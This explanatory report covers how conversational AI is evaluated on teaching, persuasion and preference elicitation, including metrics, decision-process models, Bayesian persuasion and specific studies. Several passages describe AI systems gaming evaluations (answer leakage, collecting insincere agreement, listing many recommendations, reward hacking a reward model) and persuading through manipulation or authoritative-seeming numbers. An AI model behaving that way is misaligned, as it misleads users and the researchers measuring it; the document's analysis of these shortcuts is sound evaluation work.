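# Teaching, persuasion and preference elicitation as tests of conversational AI

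## Why these three tasks are used to test conversational AI

In goal-directed dialogue, an AI system has to bring about some outcome over several turns, and researchers judge it by that outcome instead of by the quality of its individual replies. Nearly all the systems now tested are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. An LLM can easily write a good paragraph about fractions, but that does not show whether it can get a particular child to understand fractions in a quarter of an hour. Three tasks recur in research on questions of this kind: teaching someone, persuading someone, and finding out what someone wants.

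In a teaching task, a student might write, "Four is more than three, so 1/4 must be more than 1/3." The tutor asks, "If four people share a pizza instead of three, does each person get more or less?" The student replies, "Less. So the bottom number is how many people there are."

In a persuasion task, a persuader tries to change a belief or action of a persuadee. For example, the persuader asks, "Would you give part of today's pay to a children's charity?" The persuadee says, "I never know where the money ends up." The persuader can then respond to that concern by asking, "Would it help to see what this one spent it on last year?"

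Preference elicitation means finding out through conversation what a person wants, usually to recommend something. For example, a customer asks for "something outdoors on Saturday." The assistant asks whether the day should be strenuous or restful. The customer replies, "Restful, and my father, who can't manage stairs, is coming."

*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) names teaching, persuasion and preference elicitation together as tests of goal-directed dialogue, though its experiments cover only teaching and travel recommendation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups persuasion with two similar tasks, emotional support and price negotiation.

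### How they differ from booking a flight

For decades, computer systems that held conversations for a purpose were mostly designed to book things. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the textbook account of their design, which starts from a form, called a frame, with blanks called slots. A flight frame has slots for the departure city, destination, date and time. The simplest version asks a question for each empty slot, searches a database once the form is full, and reports what it found. The design goes back to GUS, a travel planner from 1977.

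Scoring such a system is fairly easy. The task success rate is the percentage of times it booked the right flight. The slot error rate is more detailed and measures the share of individual details, or slots, that the system got wrong. An assistant that enters a meeting with the right person in the right room, but at 11:30 instead of 10:30, has one slot wrong out of three. *DORA* (2021) describes two related scores for MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of about 10,400 recorded conversations. The inform rate reflects how often the system offers an entry that satisfies the user's constraints, and the success rate also requires the system to supply whatever else the user asked for.

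All this works because the user arrives with a request and can state any part of it when asked. Some very recent tests still assume this. *ToolTurns* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which the user's goal is a list of slots and values. A program plays the user and gives the relevant values when the AI asks for clarification. The AI still has to notice that it should ask, but it doesn't have to convince the user of anything or help them understand anything new.

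The border between goal-directed and task-oriented dialogue is blurry, and Hong and his coauthors treat the two terms as synonyms. Shopping is somewhere in the middle. *AcCoRD* (2026) separates a goal, such as buying running shoes, from finer preferences, such as white and under $80. Travel planning is less like simple booking. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) observes that existing systems often expect a nearly complete specification, whereas a human travel agent can start with vague wishes, propose a partial plan and revise it. Persuasion is the furthest from booking, because the person being persuaded may never have asked for the outcome. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) points out that a system that pursues only the user's goal may fail to achieve its own.

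### Why rating single replies is not enough

For years researchers scored dialogue systems by word overlap. They had the system write the next reply in a recorded human conversation and compared it with what the human had said. The usual score, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It measures the share of the system's words that also occur in the human reply, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean, with a deduction for replies that are too short. Without smoothing, the whole score is zero if any share is zero.

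*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply rejects the idea in favor of something active. The system's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is also sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0.

Comparing against more recorded replies would help with this, but not with a second problem that *DORA* raises. The people in the recordings wrote ordinary replies, which need not be the best ones for reaching the goal. If a system closely matches a mediocre salesman, that doesn't show it is good at selling.

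Human raters can recognize a good reply even when it shares no words with the recorded one, but if they see only one reply at a time, they can miss whether it serves the goal of the conversation. For example, a complete worked solution is an excellent answer to a math question but may teach the student nothing. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) base their case for judging whole conversations mainly on this problem. They describe a tutor's aim as enabling the student to solve similar problems later, which often means withholding the answer a rater would reward.

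### What makes the tasks hard

In all three tasks, the AI lacks information it needs about the person (the "hidden user state"), such as what they know, believe, like or can spend. Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding the best single reply. Hong and colleagues argue that this gives a model no incentive to look for missing information, so it makes its best guess instead. A tutor or travel agent who did the same would do badly with anyone unusual.

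An assistant can't simply ask the user for everything. In the planning task of Lin and colleagues, the assistant has a database of places to visit and the user has the preferences. Neither can reasonably recite all of it to the other, so the assistant has to work out which facts could change the decision. People also cannot always report what they want. To imitate this, the same task gives the user only rough descriptions of the preferences ("strong" or "mild," for or against) and then shows the user a score for each proposed itinerary. Similarly, a real traveler may know how a plan feels on seeing it without having been able to describe it beforehand. For persuasion, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, start from the observation that two people can express the same belief and yet need different reasons to give it up, because different experiences led them to it.

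The payoff in these tasks also comes late. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a car seller who mentions one especially attractive feature and closes the sale several turns later. Training a system on such conversations requires working out which remark led to the result, a problem known as credit assignment. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a persuader should spend early turns building rapport and asking questions, which may not persuade anyone by themselves but make persuasion easier later. A system that picks the most convincing sentence at every turn would skip these early steps.

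The three tasks also depend on how the person reacts. Chen and colleagues compare conversation to an AI's use of software tools, where each utterance is an action and each reply is an observation that informs the next action. The comparison is useful but limited, because a person, unlike a search engine, can get bored or suspicious, or change their mind partway through. Teaching and persuasion aim to change what the person thinks. In preference elicitation, such a change is more of a risk, because an assistant that talks a customer into liking whatever is in stock is persuading rather than eliciting, and the customer's "yes" sounds the same in both cases.

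Finally, success in these tasks is measured outside the conversation. In *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), one paid participant tried to persuade another to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each of them privately entered a donation amount. Someone could promise to donate and then enter zero, so the transcript alone can't show whether the persuasion worked.

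An AI that asks, waits and adapts ought to do better on these three tasks, but a good outcome does not prove that the AI did any of those things. One strong opening argument might persuade most people, and a clear lecture might teach most students. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) similarly notes that measuring a belief before and after a conversation can test whether persuasion occurred, but not when in the conversation the belief changed. To attribute the result to the back-and-forth, researchers need to take measurements during the conversation or compare it with a single message.

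### What counts as success, and how to fake it

| Task | Hidden user state | What the AI must achieve | What researchers count as success | Easiest way to score well without achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | What the student knows and where the student is mistaken | The student can solve similar problems alone | Learning gain: score on a test after teaching minus score on an equivalent test before it | Give away the answers |
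| Persuasion | What the persuadee believes, and what would count as a reason to reconsider | A real change in what the person believes or does | Persuasive effect: the difference in opinion or behavior between people who talked with the persuader and a control group; in simulations, often just a "yes" or a stated change of mind | Collect a polite "yes" that the person does not mean |
| Preference elicitation | Tastes, budget and constraints, some of them not yet put into words | A recommendation that suits the person | Acceptance of the recommendation; in simulations, a match with an item chosen in advance | Recommend many items until one is right |

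The teaching shortcut is called answer leakage, and its definition has to be fairly strict to be useful. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts it as leakage when a tutor helping with 2 × 12 says "24" or even "20 + 4." The tutor may still confirm a step the student has already taken. Leakage does the most damage when the test after the lesson repeats a problem from the lesson, because the student only has to copy the answer. Copying helps much less when the test uses a new problem of the same kind.

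Tests of recommendations need to distinguish acceptance from fit. Acceptance means that the person says yes, while fit is how well the recommended item matches what the person wants, or would want if well informed. A pushy assistant can get acceptance without fit. An assistant could also include the right item simply by listing everything, so researchers can report one-shot success, the share of conversations in which the first item recommended is the right one.

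The table does not settle whether persuasion by deceit should count as success. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any intentional effort to influence opinions, beliefs or behavior through communication. This includes both rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by planting a false belief. A donation obtained by lying counts as a success under most scoring methods. Whether it should depends on whether the researcher is testing for a useful skill or a dangerous one, and both kinds of study exist.

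### Simulated users and LLM judges

Conversations with people are slow and expensive to arrange, so much of the research replaces the person with a simulated user, an LLM told to play the student, persuadee or customer. Researchers typically give it a private description, such as an indecisive traveler who would love a cooking class, and instruct it not to reveal this outright. They can teach the same simulated student two different lessons without it remembering the first, and test a con artist's tactics on a simulated persuadee without harming anyone.

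Abdulhai and colleagues built their benchmark on simulated conversation partners, and they warn that the simulated replies might often differ drastically from human behavior. They offer the benchmark as a way to compare training methods, and explicitly not as a measure of how well a model talks to people.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a conversation and scores it, or decides whether the goal was reached. It might answer a narrow question, such as whether the tutor gave away the solution, or rate persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Dementaviciute and colleagues also list other scorers, including models trained on human ratings, the simulated persuadee's report of its belief, and plain rules, such as checking whether a payment went through. Rules are the hardest to dispute, but they only work where success can be checked definitively. An LLM judge is more flexible but has its own biases.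 If related models play the tutor, the student and the judge, they may all share the same errors about what counts as good teaching.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) sorts studies of tutoring by the strongest claim each can support. From weakest to strongest, the five levels are evidence about single responses or components, evidence of sound teaching practice, effects on how a task or conversation goes, measured learning in real students, and learning that lasts or carries over to new material. The ranking doesn't measure how carefully a study was done, so a sloppy experiment with real students can be worse research than a careful study with an LLM judge.

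### Reading an experiment with people

People who choose to chat with an AI about a charity may donate more than people who don't because they were more generous to begin with. Randomly assigning people to talk with the AI or join a control group removes this problem, since any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Wang and colleagues also randomly assigned which of two participants would persuade and which would listen, so that persuaders with a certain style did not end up facing a certain type of person.

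A control group that does nothing creates another problem, because ten minutes of friendly conversation might make people more generous whatever the subject. An active control group therefore has a conversation of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as cooking. Any remaining difference between the groups is then due to what the AI said about the charity.

If 50 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the control group donate, the difference is 10 percentage points. This is also a 25 percent increase, because 10 is a quarter of 40, and headline writers generally prefer this larger number.

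Tests use different scales, so researchers often express differences between scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the taught group scores 3 points higher than the control group, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a student from the middle of the control group to ahead of about 62 percent of it.

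A confidence interval shows how much of a result could be luck. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95 percent intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, the interval around that 10-point difference in donors runs from roughly −4 to 24 percentage points, so researchers cannot rule out that the AI made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14.

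Papers on AI also report many figures with a ± sign, which is easy to misread as marking a confidence interval. In Chen and colleagues' tables, for instance, the number after the sign is the standard deviation across three runs of the same benchmark. A small standard deviation means that the benchmark gives similar scores when rerun with the same simulated partners, but it doesn't measure how much real people would differ from those partners.

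## Formal models of a conversation with a goal

Asking a question delays the answer. To work out when a question is worth the delay, researchers treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of situations in which someone acts repeatedly and each action affects what happens next. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the AI's next utterance. The transition is the person's reply, which is partly random and produces the new state. The reward is a number that the AI receives, in these tasks usually only at the end. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every extra turn, so a success now counts for more than the same success later. An AI that receives a reward r after T extra turns therefore gets γ^T × r, and the best policy (a rule for choosing what to say in every state) maximizes the average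 of this number.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. That works for chess, where the board shows everything, but a person's reply also depends on things that no transcript contains. Hong and colleagues therefore use an extended version, the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, which adds a variable z for the hidden user state. This state affects both how the person replies and which outcomes earn a reward. The AI never sees z, but it can infer something about it from the replies. A language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply can respond to signs of z without writing down a guess.

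In the teaching task, z is the learner's background knowledge. Someone who asks what "behavior cloning" is (training an AI to imitate examples) may or may not have heard of machine learning. In the travel task, z includes the activities the customer would enjoy and the customer's budget, family and personality. Personality matters because an indecisive customer should hear only a few options at a time. In a persuasion task, z would be what the person being persuaded believes and why. The reward measures success, such as the learning gain or the amount donated. In the travel task, it is 1 for the right activity and 0 for a wrong one.

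### What a question is worth

The travel task has 18 activities in six categories, such as food, shopping and wellness. Suppose that each category contains three activities, and that the customer would enjoy exactly one of the 18, with each equally likely to be that one. Suppose also that the first recommendation ends the conversation, and that γ is 0.9 per question.

An assistant that recommends something at once is right 1 time in 18, which gives a value of about 0.06. If it first asks about the category, three activities remain and it is right 1 time in 3, so the discounted value is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. A second question that distinguishes the three activities makes success certain and raises the value to 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The assistant should therefore ask both questions, even though neither brings a reward by itself.

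A training algorithm can find this out by working backward. Once the assistant knows the category, a guess is worth 0.33 and another question 0.90, so reaching that point is worth 0.90. Asking the first question leads there one turn later, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, compared with 0.06 for guessing right away. Each of these figures is a Q-value, the reward that an action is expected to lead to eventually if the AI acts well afterward.

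The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact discount. The assistant should ask only one question if γ is below 1/3, and should guess at once only if γ is below 1/6, which would mean a very impatient customer. Vague customers don't change the conclusion either. If only half of the questions got a usable answer and the assistant kept asking until it had one, asking would still be worth about 0.67. How much the assistant already knows matters more. If it is 95 percent sure of the right activity, it should recommend that activity immediately, because even a question that removed all doubt would be worth only 0.90.

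The rule that the first recommendation ends the conversation also matters because it prevents an assistant from raising its score by making many guesses. If a wrong recommendation only used up a turn, an assistant that named the activities one after another would score about 0.47 without asking anything. If it could list all 18 in one message and get credit for the right one, it would score a perfect 1.

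### Why training on single replies does not teach an AI to ask

Suppose that developers reward each reply separately, according to whether it contains the right activity. A question always earns 0, while an immediate guess earns 1/18 on average. Training on more conversations doesn't change this, because rewarding each reply separately amounts to setting γ to 0. If some activities are more popular than others, the model will learn to recommend the most popular one to everybody.

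Developers could instead teach the model to ask by having human raters reward good questions directly, but Hong and colleagues point out that this relies on raters recognizing which questions are useful. Developers could also just instruct the model to ask questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried this with a small model in *CollabLLM* and found modest improvements, but the model sometimes asked for unnecessary clarification. In the travel example, asking a question whose answer cannot change the recommendation just reduces the value by a tenth.

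Their own method has a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, and rewards the reply with the average score of these continuations. The score combines success at the task with an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, minus a penalty for length. A question can now earn a high reward if the conversations that follow it go well.

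To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues compared rewards based on the next one, two or three turns with rewards for the immediate reply alone. On a document-writing task, looking ahead brought documents closer to what the user intended, reduced the text the user had to read and raised ratings for interactivity. The higher interactivity ratings are the least surprising result, since the training rewarded something very similar. In a separate study, 201 crowdworkers wrote documents with either the model trained to look ahead or a conventionally trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the new model and the work took 10.4 percent less time, so the benefit extended beyond simulated users.

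Looking ahead doesn't help if the reward is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over several turns to get high scores from a reward model, which stands in for human raters. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on a separate test, MindEval, rose at first and then fell. One habit the model picked up was asking several questions in a single reply. The travel example avoids this problem only because it defines success as naming the right activity, which is easy to check against an answer written in advance.

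### Finding out what is in someone's head, and changing it

In the hidden-parameter model, z stays the same throughout the conversation, and the assistant's questions change only what the assistant knows about z. This suits preference elicitation if the customer's preferences exist before the conversation rather than forming during it. Researchers then need only one measurement to judge the result, because they can compare the recommendation with what the customer wanted all along.

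Teaching and persuasion, unlike elicitation, aim to change z. A student who did not understand fractions at the start should understand them at the end, so the model must let z change from turn to turn, partly in response to what the AI says. The teaching task of Hong and colleagues covers only half of this, because the tutor has to find out what the learner already knows and fit the explanation to it, which is closer to elicitation. The learner may not remember an explanation even if it suits their background perfectly.

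If the aim is to change z, it has to be measured before the conversation as well as after. Suppose two students both score 80 percent after a lesson, but one would have scored 80 before it and the other 40. A reward based on the final score would be the same for both lessons, and a tutor could maximize it by picking strong students. A persuader could likewise score well by talking mostly to people who already agree. Subtracting the earlier score fixes this, although a control group is still necessary.

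A tutor that changes z still has to infer it, because a student who thinks that 1/4 is more than 1/3 needs a different lesson from one who has merely misread the question. This diagnosis can use up turns that the tutor could have spent teaching.

### Persuading a buyer who reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a persuader can benefit even when the listener is perfectly rational. In their model, a sender decides what information to provide, and a receiver uses it to choose an action. The receiver is "Bayesian," meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require, and she knows that the sender wants to influence her.

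Suppose a product suits 30 percent of shoppers, and neither the seller nor the shoppers know which ones. A shopper buys if she is at least 50 percent sure the product suits her. Without more information nobody buys, because each shopper is only 30 percent sure. The seller can offer a test, such as a trial or a questionnaire, and choose how accurate it is. Shoppers know how the test works, and the seller must report the result truthfully.

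The seller can do better with a test that is wrong in a carefully chosen way than with a perfect test. Of every 100 shoppers, the product suits 30. With a perfect test, those 30 find this out and buy, and the other 70 leave. The seller's better test recommends the product to all 30 and also to 30 of the other 70. A shopper who gets a recommendation knows that the product suits half of the 60 people who get one, so she is exactly 50 percent sure that it suits her, and she buys. The remaining 40 learn that the product doesn't suit them.

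| What the test reveals | Buyers per 100 shoppers | Buyers whom the product suits | Buyers whom it does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| What is best for the seller | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The seller can't persuade more shoppers than this. If the test recommended the product to 31 unsuited shoppers instead of 30, a shopper who got a recommendation would have only a 30 in 61 chance, or 49 percent, of being suited to it, and nobody would buy. More generally, information can make some shoppers more confident only by making others less confident, because the average of their beliefs has to stay at 30 percent. If a share q of shoppers end up at least 50 percent sure, then 0.5 × q cannot be more than 0.3, so q cannot be more than 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition "Bayes plausibility" and prove that it is the only limit that the receiver's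 rationality places on the sender. Their own example uses the same numbers for a prosecutor and a judge, who convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

The seller gains because a shopper's belief affects her decision only when it crosses the threshold for buying. A shopper whose confidence falls from 30 percent to zero wasn't going to buy anyway, so the seller loses no sale. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a car salesman may similarly want to tell some customers that a car is not for them, because this makes his recommendation more credible to the rest.

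A higher acceptance rate thus doesn't imply a better fit, even when nobody lies or makes a mistake. A benchmark that counts purchases would score the seller's favorite test twice as high as the perfect one, but half of the buyers under the seller's favorite end up with the wrong product. Suppose that a suitable product is worth +1 to a buyer and an unsuitable one −1. The perfect test then gives shoppers a total benefit of 30, while the seller's favorite gives them 30 − 30 = 0, the same as no information.

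All of this depends on the seller being unable to change or hide the result, an assumption called commitment. Without it, the seller would be tempted to recommend the product to everyone, shoppers would learn to ignore the recommendation, and sales would fall back to zero. The assumption is reasonable for a free software trial, where customers see the result themselves, or for a drug trial that researchers have to register in advance, but less so for a chatbot that can say anything.

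The model is still useful without commitment, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't do better with any other form of communication to a rational receiver. If a chatbot sold this product to 80 percent of such shoppers, it must have relied on something other than sound reasoning, such as false beliefs or politeness. But to apply this check to real people, researchers would need to know how likely the product is to suit them and how sure they have to be before they buy.

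### Using the theory to test language models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned this model into a benchmark in which language models play both the sender and the receiver. They took several hundred claims from collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and the website debate.org. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver reports its support on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuasion gain is the change in this score. The sender sends a single message in the one-round version, while in the three-round version the receiver can ask questions and the sender can respond.

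The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive sender, moved it by 0.23 points in one round and by 1.27 points in three. The gains were 0.14 and 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o, and 0.04 and 0.42 when Llama also played the sender. Cheng and You conclude that persuasive power depends on the structure of the interaction as well as the quality of the model. But three rounds also give the sender about three times as many words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from adapting to the receiver's questions.

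They also trained a smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for persuasion gains. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved against two receivers it hadn't trained with, so it hadn't only learned the quirks of one model.

The main weakness is that the scores depend heavily on the receiver. When Cheng and You kept DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and replaced the receiver with Mistral-7B, another small model, the one-round gain rose from 0.23 to 1.48. Against Mistral, even the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama gained 1.21 points in one round, about five times as much as DeepSeek-R1 had gained against the original receiver. The benefit of extra rounds also shrank, from about 1 point to about 0.3. The scores can rank senders against a given receiver, but they don't measure how far any of them would move a person.

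Cheng and You checked the receiver against human judgment by asking 45 people to read conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the original receiver and assess how the receiver's opinion changed. The participants found the direction of the change reasonable in 77 percent of cases in the first round and 85 percent in the third, and rated the reasonableness of its size at about 5 out of 7. The reactions therefore looked plausible to readers, but Cheng and You did not measure whether the same arguments changed the readers' own opinions.

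The theory gives another reason for doubt. If the receiver were Bayesian and had accurate expectations to begin with, its average belief over many claims would not rise. Its average score could still rise a little, because a seven-point scale has thresholds that a sender can exploit, just as the seller exploited the 50 percent threshold. But if the seven points represent evenly spaced levels of belief, this effect adds less than one point. A gain of 1.27 therefore suggests that the receiver was too skeptical at the start or too easily impressed later. In one sample conversation, the sender supports its claim with precise statistics about prison sentences, and the receiver calls them "particularly striking" although it has no way to check them. The receiver's instructions state that the sender uses information objectively, but the sender's instructions don't require this.

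He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to do without a commitment that both sides know in advance. Their persuader describes its own honesty in its message, for example by saying that if a car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 percent chance that the seller is lying. In the shopping example, the ideal statement would be that the seller recommends the product to 30 of the 70 people it doesn't suit, or 43 percent. The buyer can then do the same calculation as before, but has to take the seller's word for the percentage, which a dishonest seller could make up.

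In one setting, simulated persuadees accepted 98 percent of the time when DeepSeek-V3.1's message included a full calculation, compared with 58 percent when it made a simple appeal. He and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning was responsible, using a newer DeepSeek model on both sides. Among persuadees that knew the theory, correct calculations won acceptance 80 percent of the time and incorrect ones 56 percent. But irrelevant calculations still won acceptance 75 percent of the time, which suggests that much of the effect came from numbers making the message seem authoritative. Small persuadee models also tended to accept regardless of the argument. When 25 AI researchers compared the messages, they preferred a version in everyday language overall, while LLM judges tended to prefer the one with the calculations.

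## Agents trained and tested on recorded or generated conversations

In theory, an AI rewarded at the end of a conversation should learn to ask useful questions along the way. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers tried to teach language models to do this using fixed collections of conversations. People wrote the earliest of these, and other language models wrote most of the later ones. The experiments mostly used GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3.5 (2022), which are far weaker than current models. Their scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the difficulties in measuring success remain.

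### A thousand human requests for a donation

Much of the work on persuasion started from PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations about donating that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 1,017 typed conversations between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The persuaders received tips on persuasion with sample sentences, while the persuadees knew only that they would be discussing a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, participants could privately donate up to their whole payment for the task to Save the Children.

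Of the persuadees, 54 percent donated, and the average donation was $0.35. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have donated without persuasion. Many might have, because 42 percent of the persuaders also donated, although nobody was assigned to persuade them.

To find out what the persuaders did, research assistants labeled every sentence in 300 of the conversations. They distinguished ten strategies, of which seven are appeals:

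- logical arguments
- emotional appeals
- evidence of the charity's credibility
- "foot in the door," which means starting with a very small request
- "self-modeling," in which persuaders say they will donate too
- personal stories
- practical information about how to donate

The other three are questions about the persuadee's knowledge of the charity, their opinion of it, and their own life, such as whether they have children. Appeals to credibility were the most common, at 18 percent of all sentences.

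Only practical information had a statistically significant link with donating across all persuadees. Wang and colleagues point out that the causation may be reversed, since people who have already decided to donate are more likely to ask how. Any system that learns from recordings has the same problem, because the recordings show which remarks came before a donation but not which caused it.

The labels also show that many persuadees did not keep their promises. In the 300 conversations, 236 persuadees agreed to donate. When they entered an amount in private, 88 of them (37 percent) gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised.

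Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, trained GPT-2 models on these conversations and tested them on real people. They started with a model that imitated the human persuaders, but it tended to repeat itself and contradict what the user had said, for example by thanking someone for a donation they had just refused. They tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded actions more likely. At each point in a recorded conversation, the model drafted several replies. Drafts that used a persuasion strategy received a higher reward than repetitive or inconsistent ones, and the human persuader's actual reply received the highest. The reward did not depend on whether anyone donated.

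Shi and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. One person spent three hours marking which of the model's draft replies were acceptable, and a small program learned from those marks to pick replies. About 50 people talked with each version of the system. The original imitator raised an average of $0.33. With a filter for bad replies and the program that picked good ones, it raised $0.62, and 72 percent of people donated. When reinforcement learning was added, the figures were $0.53 and 61 percent. Because so few people took part, the 95 percent interval for the difference in donation rates runs from about −7 to 29 percentage points. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning did harm, but they give no sign that it raised more money.

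### Training on imagined conversations

Most tasks have no equivalent of PersuasionForGood. In 2023, Hong and colleagues got around this by having GPT-3.5 write the conversations, 50,000 for a teaching task and 50,000 for the travel task. Their method has four steps:

1. **Personas.** The researchers ask GPT-3.5 what kinds of people the agent might meet. For teaching, it listed four levels of knowledge, from layman to researcher. For travel, it listed five types of customer, including an adventurer, an indecisive traveler and a family planner.
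2. **Conversations with a set outcome.** A program picks a persona and decides whether the agent will succeed or fail. GPT-3.5 then writes both sides of a conversation that is supposed to end that way.
3. **Revision.** GPT-3.5 rewrites the conversation so that the person doesn't reveal everything immediately and the ending matches the chosen outcome. In one example, GPT-3.5 had instructions to write a failure, but the customer happily accepted a $150 package. The rewrite turned this into a polite refusal.
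4. **Training.** A small GPT-2 model learns from the finished conversations by offline reinforcement learning. "Offline" means that it never talks to anyone during training.

Each conversation brings a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. From these rewards, the algorithm estimates Q, the Q-value of each possible next word, and V, the value of the conversation so far. It then adjusts the probabilities that the model would use if it were only imitating the data:

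new probability ∝ imitation probability × e^(β(Q − V))

The constant β controls the size of the adjustment. If β is 2 and a word is worth 0.5 more than the conversation so far, the program multiplies the word's probability by e, or about 2.7, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Offline training can't test unusual replies, so offline algorithms also keep their estimates low for replies that are rare in the data.

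This approach is attractive mainly because the model can learn from failures. Suppose in one conversation the agent asks a good question and finds out that the customer loves food and has little money, but then fails by recommending an expensive tour. In another, the customer volunteers the same information and the agent successfully recommends a cheap cooking class. If a model is trained to imitate only successful conversations, its training data leaves out the good question. Reinforcement learning can combine the question from the first conversation with the recommendation from the second, a process researchers call trajectory stitching.

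The weakness is that GPT-3.5 also invents the outcomes. In the example with the $150 package, the agent fails in the rewritten version because all of its food tours now exceed the customer's budget, not because it asks worse questions. A model could learn from such conversations that offering something cheap leads to success, whether or not the travel agency sells it.

The teaching data have a similar problem. In a sample lesson, the teacher wrongly explains that behavior cloning combines imitation with trial and error, when it uses only imitation. The imaginary learner is impressed anyway, and the lesson counts as a success.

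### Twelve people and fifty simulated customers

Hong and colleagues compared their trained model with GPT-3.5 prompted to gather information before answering. Twelve people talked with each system three times per task, in random order and without knowing which was which, and then rated both from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
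|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Asked useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

People clearly preferred the trained model as a teacher, probably in part because it asked one easy question at a time, while GPT-3.5 tended to send a whole questionnaire at once. For travel, the 0.3-point difference in accomplishing the task may be due to chance, since such a result typically varies by about 0.24 points (its standard error).

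Nobody took a test after the lessons, so the ratings show that people liked the teaching, not that they learned more from it. Someone who had just been wrongly told that behavior cloning involves trial and error would have had no reason to give a low rating.

The travel task has a more objective measure because each simulated customer has a favorite activity that the agent must name. GPT-3.5 played 50 customers, in conversations of up to 15 messages each.

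| Result with 50 simulated customers | GPT-3.5 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation was right (one-shot success) | 18% | 44% |
| Right recommendation by the end | 82% | 86% |
| Average length of a message, in tokens (words or pieces of words) | 118 | 43 |

The two systems did about equally well by the end, with a difference of 4 points (95 percent interval roughly −10 to 18). GPT-3.5 often succeeded by recommending a range of activities, a shortcut that one-shot success is meant to expose. On that measure, the trained model was ahead by 26 points (interval about 9 to 43), so luck is an unlikely explanation.

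This is the best evidence in the study that the training taught the model to ask before recommending. But GPT-3.5 had also written all the training conversations, so the model was in effect trained on the same customers it was tested on. Hong and colleagues note that these customers were unusually easy to question because they knew what they liked and said so.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning was better than imitating the successful conversations. They played difficult users themselves, such as a customer who balks at the price of a luxury shopping tour. The imitation model promised to respect the customer's budget but suggested nothing new, while the reinforcement learning model suggested local markets. The 12 participants read such conversations and rated reinforcement learning 3.8 for accomplishing the travel task, against 1.6 for imitation. However, the researchers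 used only three situations per task and chose them because they expected imitation to struggle, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

### Guessing games and a stubborn car dealer

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the training methods more systematically in LMRL Gym, also from 2023. Three of its eight tasks are conversations. In 20 Questions, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 158 objects. In Guess My City, it has to identify one of 100 cities and can also ask open questions. In both games, the agent loses a point for every question that doesn't name the answer, so it does best by narrowing the possibilities quickly. These games are the simplest form of preference elicitation, since the partner knows the answer and has no reason to be vague.

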